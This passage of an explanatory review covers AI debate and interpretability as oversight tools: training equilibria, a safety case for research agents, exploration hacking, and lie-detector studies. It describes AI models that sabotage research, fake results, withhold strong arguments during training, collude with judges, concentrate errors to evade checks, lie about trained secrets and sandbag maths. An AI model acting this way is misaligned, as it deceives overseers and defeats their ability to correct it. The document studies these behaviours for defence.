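Chen and colleagues therefore give the players an oracle, an imaginary tool that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Earlier work showed that, in general, an efficient player with such an oracle can still have a regret of around √*N*, which here is 2⁵⁰⁰, so its average regret would not shrink in any feasible number of rounds. A player who always gives the exact best reply to the past is predictable, and the opponent can exploit this.

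Adding random noise to the payoffs before the oracle picks a reply makes the player harder to predict. Total regret after *T* rounds then grows only as √(*T* ln *N*). With 1,000-bit replies and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret falls to 0.01 after about 7 million rounds, ignoring constant factors, which is far fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰.

Real training has no such oracle. Reinforcement learning makes small changes to what a model already tends to write, so it can miss a much better reply that the model never tries. The guarantee also applies only to the average of all rounds. Two players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors can match the equilibrium on average without either ever playing it. A developer deploys one version of Alice, which could come from a bad point in the cycle.

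Chen and colleagues also tried noise in real debates, though without training the debaters. GPT-3.5 debated 100 questions about stories. The judge answered significantly more questions correctly when the debaters chose their words more randomly and saw slightly distorted scores (*p* = 0.045). This was the best of three noisy versions, and the test checked only for improvement, so the result could easily be due to chance.

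Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by having versions of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. They saw no clear cycles. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and Alice about 40%. This is reassuring about the possible instability described in the 2018 paper, but players can stop improving without being in equilibrium. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the two roles may interfere with each other because one model plays both.

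Training can also reach an equilibrium of a different game from the one in the proofs, which assume a judge who follows the protocol. The judge in these experiments gave in to long critiques. With that judge and no word limit, getting everything rejected may be Bob's best strategy, and better training would only make him do it more consistently.

A stricter test would be to freeze the trained Alice and train a new Bob against her for much longer. If the new Bob won far more often than the old Bob, then Alice and the old Bob had not been in equilibrium. Researchers could then use problems with known answers to check whether the new Bob won by exposing real errors or by getting correct solutions rejected.

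## What is left for interpretability research to check

To rely on a debate-trained system, a developer has to combine proofs, experiments with judges and training results into one argument that the system is safe, known as a safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case and acknowledge its gaps. They expect that closing one of the most serious gaps will take new methods for examining a model's internals.

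### Four claims and the evidence for them

In the sketch, an AI company has an agent do AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. To rule this out, the company has to establish four claims.

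| Claim | Game analysis | Human experiments | Training results | Inspecting internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system plays the debate game well | Can prove that good players exist | No | Can show that progress has levelled off | Could show whether the system held back better moves |
| Good play means correct answers | Can prove it for a judge who follows the rules | Can measure how often people misjudge | Can compare answers with known ones | Could show whether an AI judge misreports what people think |
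| Answers stay correct in deployment | Can limit the damage while retraining catches up | No | Can show that retraining works fast enough | Could find situations in which the system would behave differently |
| The setting tolerates some errors | No | No | Can estimate the error rate | Could show whether the remaining errors are coordinated |

Most research on debate bears on the second claim. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so the claim is about accuracy, not sincerity. Since nobody can check the answers directly, the sketch compares debate with a process in which simulated human judges consider every branch of every argument, which would be far too large to run. A proof has to show that debate gives almost the same answers as this process, and experiments have to show that people judge the individual questions well enough. The process must also be stable, as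 in prover-estimator debate, and Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for this blank.

The judges in this process are AI models that simulate people. Such a model could deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues would address this risk by showing that the judge model could not carry out such a scheme, but they doubt that this approach will work for very capable judges.

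The fourth claim depends mostly on threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker could do harm. The company estimates how many bad actions sabotage would take and compares that number with the system's error rate. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, sabotage needs at least 25 bad ones, and the system errs on 1% of actions. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in 20,000 will contain 25 or more. But a system could have the same average error rate by behaving perfectly in 99 runs and taking 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs, but does not stop a system from concentrating its errors in one. Retraining would prevent this only if the debates revealed the errors in time.

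Before using a paper, the company would also have a separately trained checker debate it several times, and would reject the paper if any debate went against it. A false paper with a 10% chance of surviving each debate would survive three independent debates only 0.1% of the time. But it would survive all three if the same point decided each debate and the judges were systematically wrong about that point.

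The argument covers only low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause serious harm. If a single action could be catastrophic, even a very low error rate might be too high, and retraining would come too late.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Alignment researchers tend instead to justify a system after building it. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because developers choose the setting before training and keep correcting the system during use. But it covers only research sabotage and leaves out other hazards, such as the agent escaping from the datacentre.

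### Debaters who avoid their best arguments

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model does. A model that understood this could deliberately avoid a strong move so that training would not reinforce it. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Bob might withhold good counterarguments because he doesn't want people to know about them, and some of Alice's false answers would then go unpunished.

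Suppose a decisive reply would normally come up in one debate in 1,000. In 10,000 training debates it would appear about ten times, and because it wins, training would make it more common. If Bob suppressed it to one debate in ten million, it would have only a 0.1% chance of appearing even once in those 10,000 debates. His reward would level off, and his trainers would have no way to know he could have done better.

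A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that debaters have reached an equilibrium. Bob stopped improving early in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. A noisy judge was a much simpler explanation than a deliberate plan, but the curve alone can't show which was the cause.

The sketch requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable one, but they suggest several approaches.

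One check is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her, which would also test whether the two are at an equilibrium. But if the model that plays both roles has an incentive to withhold an argument during training, Bob may still withhold it after the further training.

The developer could also use best-of-N sampling on a weaker model that it trusts. If the trusted model finds a winning critique in 30 debates out of 100 and the trained Bob finds one in only 20, Bob is missing arguments he should be able to find. This comparison sets a minimum for Bob's performance, but it can't reveal that he is withholding an argument that the trusted model can't find.

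Examining the network might get around this limit. One suggestion is to use formal explanations of how the network works to predict whether training stopped because it reached an equilibrium or because the model failed to explore. Another is to study how the trained network would respond to small changes in its training data. If a few extra examples would raise its reward sharply, it may have been close to a strategy it was avoiding. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect to need new techniques like these, and they recommend testing them on models built to hold back deliberately.

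The developer only has to find out whether the model could have earned much more reward. This is a narrower task than deciding whether the model is scheming, which nobody has defined precisely. But the answer is reassuring only if the reward is sound, so exploration guarantees can't replace work on the judge.

### Why a transcript doesn't reveal belief

When Bob attacked correct solutions late in the same experiment, he may have known they were correct and lied, he may have been mistaken, or training may have given him a habit of objecting, with no view about whether his objections were true. The transcript could be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If Bob was mistaken, he needs to get better at mathematics. If he lied, he needs rules that penalize lying. If he objected out of habit, a lie detector may not flag his objections, because he didn't believe they were false.

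In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) similarly count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may learn to produce the words without any sense of asserting something false.

The safety case requires correct answers, but a debater's beliefs and aims also matter because they affect how far the results of training can be trusted to carry over. Developers measure accuracy on questions whose answers they know, and a system that could recognise such questions might answer them correctly and lie on others.

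Debating every answer during deployment removes the simplest form of this problem, because the system is always being tested. It could still look for occasions when the test would fail. Buhl and colleagues worry about a system that produces harmful outputs only where the judges cannot catch them. Researchers can't detect this pattern from the verdicts, because the verdicts are wrong in those cases.

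### Ways to combine debate with interpretability

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested letting a debater inspect its opponent's internals. Bob might then be able to show the judge that Alice had worked out one answer and stated another. He would have a reason to look for such evidence because exposing Alice would win him the debate. If the judge could confirm Bob's measurement, it would work like the verified quotations in the reading experiments, since Alice could not invent different activations.

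The judge would also have to understand what the measurement meant, and Bob could choose a misleading one. The reward creates another problem, because every time Bob's evidence defeats Alice, training makes her less likely to show that kind of evidence again. She might become more honest, or her dishonesty might take a form that Bob's tools can't detect. Hubinger proposed this but didn't run an experiment. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues and by Guan and Hou, the debaters had only text to work with.

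A developer could instead keep the measurements out of the game and use them to monitor the debaters. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations whether, for example, the model is lying. Because a debater's reward would not depend on the probe, training would put less pressure on the debater to evade it. The developer would have to respond to a warning without using it directly in the reward, for instance by stopping the training run and looking for a fault in the rules.

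Probes could be especially useful against obfuscated arguments. In the physics debates, the dishonest debater at least knew that the answer was wrong. An accurate probe might therefore detect that such a debater did not believe the conclusion, without examining the steps of the argument.

Debates with assigned sides also make it easy to collect training examples for such a probe, because the experimenter knows which debater has the wrong answer and can first check that the model knows the right one. But the model lies in these debates because it was prompted to, while a debater that chooses its own answer may lie because it learned to during training. A probe has to detect both kinds of lies, and Cooney and colleagues found that probes fail on the kind learned in training.

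Debate could also help interpretability research, with debaters arguing about what happens inside another model. Suppose Alice says that a pattern of activations represents the user's gender, and Bob says that it only tracks grammatical gender in French. The judge could have someone suppress the pattern and see whether the model's answers to English questions change. This resembles the games of Kovařík and Carey, in which the debate ends with a single check on the world.

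The method would have the usual weaknesses of debate. An explanation with thousands of parts could contain a flaw that neither debater can find, and two debaters with similar hidden aims might both avoid the right explanation. A first experiment could use models with known secrets, so that the experimenters could score the judge's verdicts. Cooney and colleagues have released 13 models that would suit this.

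### How well current lie detectors work

Cooney and colleagues, who carried out their study at the UK AI Security Institute, tested four ways of detecting lies:

- A second model reads the private reasoning that the first model writes before it answers.
- A classifier asks unrelated yes-or-no questions after the statement and looks at the probabilities that the model gives to each reply.
- An older type of probe looks for signs of deception in the model's activations.
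- A new probe, called Did-You-Lie, uses activations from conversations that include a follow-up question about the statement.

The researchers first tested lies that a prompt had asked for. They used only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then gave the model one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that induced lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. This gave about 5,000 test cases. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

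Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and detector accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. This is encouraging for oversight, since stronger models could have been harder to read.

The second test used models that had learned to lie during training. Earlier studies had used such models, but Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these models and found little evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. If a model has no such hidden belief, a detector that finds no lie may be right.

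They therefore trained 13 new models, each with a secret that influenced its behaviour. One assumed that the user was a woman. When asked for a French translation, it used feminine forms and explained why in its private reasoning. When the user asked directly whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did so. Others invented academic citations, promoted themselves over rival systems, or deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English.

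The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing gives 0.5. On prompted lies, the three detectors that don't read private reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 for the models that the 13 were based on. On trained lies, the new probe's score fell to 0.65, and the two older methods' scores fell to 0.52 and 0.50. The model that read the private reasoning scored highest, at 0.82.

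That last figure is probably too high for models in general. The researchers confirmed each secret by finding it in the model's reasoning, so they selected for lies that a reader of the reasoning could catch. They could hardly avoid this, because showing that a model secretly believes something already requires some way of detecting the lie. Detecting lies would remain a problem with a debater that kept its aims out of its written reasoning too.

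These scores are far below what a safety case would need. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a debater is hiding a harmful goal, and asks it directly. If a detector is right 65% of the time for both lies and honest answers, and it judges the debater's denial honest, the chance falls only to about 12%. With a detector that is right 82% of the time, it falls to about 5%. Repeating the question helps only if the detector's errors are independent, and it may well make the same error each time.

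A weak detector can still help choose what to investigate, but it will produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 answers are lies, a detector that is right 65% of the time flags six or seven of the lies and about 347 honest answers. At 82%, it flags about eight lies and 178 honest answers.

Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could still plausibly help as one auditing tool among several, but they consider current detectors far too unreliable to support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal".

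The tests were also fairly easy for the detectors. The 13 models had 27 billion parameters each and fairly simple secrets, and nobody trained them to evade detection. Debate training would push models to evade any probe that affected the reward. However, Did-You-Lie did noticeably better than the older methods on trained lies, so detectors don't inevitably fall to near chance. Older results also need to be read with care. Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which a probe had caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate, and found a fault in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

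Even a perfect lie detector would not provide an exploration guarantee by itself. The developer could ask Bob whether he had held back a stronger argument, but Bob might not know. Cooney and colleagues think a model can probably have harmful goals without being aware enough of them to report them honestly. In that case, the developer would have to look for signs of the goal, or of the unused strategy, in the network itself.

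### Whether oversight can keep up with stronger models

In August 2026, Irving argued about scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Irving helped invent debate and worked on both the safety case and the lie-detector study. They spoke for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference, and the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

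If Yudkowsky is right, dividing the work between debate and interpretability doesn't solve the problem, because the same institutions would have to develop both, decide when the evidence was good enough and hold back a system that failed. A better probe would help only if they could do this.

Although Irving disagrees, he is not confident in present methods. In a separate 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that nobody can yet prove that any oversight method would work for superintelligent models, even in a simplified mathematical setting. He described the leading companies' plans as a mixture of training models to have good character, having models help supervise themselves, and monitoring models closely, including with interpretability. He thinks this mixture could work but sees no strong argument that it will.

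His main concern is that the evidence comes from models less capable than the ones that matter. He compares training against a weak judge to training a Go program against a fixed, weak opponent. The program learns moves that beat this opponent but then loses badly to a strong one. He also says that current models can sustain adversarial reasoning for only a few turns before their accuracy declines, whereas human debaters can continue for hours. Experiments with short debates may therefore miss problems that appear only in long ones.

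Irving hopes theory can go beyond these experiments, because researchers can write down a model of a superintelligent debater and prove that one protocol fails and another succeeds before such a system exists. He also expects AI to speed up this work, because a computer can check a proof. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, is starting with learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, model personas, agent foundations and philosophy. He does not expect all of these to succeed but hopes a few will.

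Interpretability is not on that initial list, but the safety case Irving co-wrote depends on something like it for exploration guarantees. A proof about a protocol assumes that the players try to win, and somebody still has to check whether a particular trained model does. His plan leaves that check to other researchers, and the lie-detector results suggest they are not close to completing it.

There are also errors that neither approach can catch. In the interview, Irving described obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem for every kind of scalable oversight. A probe can help only if the model internally represents its answer as false. If the model represents a false answer as true and the judge accepts it, there is no hidden belief to find, and a developer would need a better protocol or a more capable critic.
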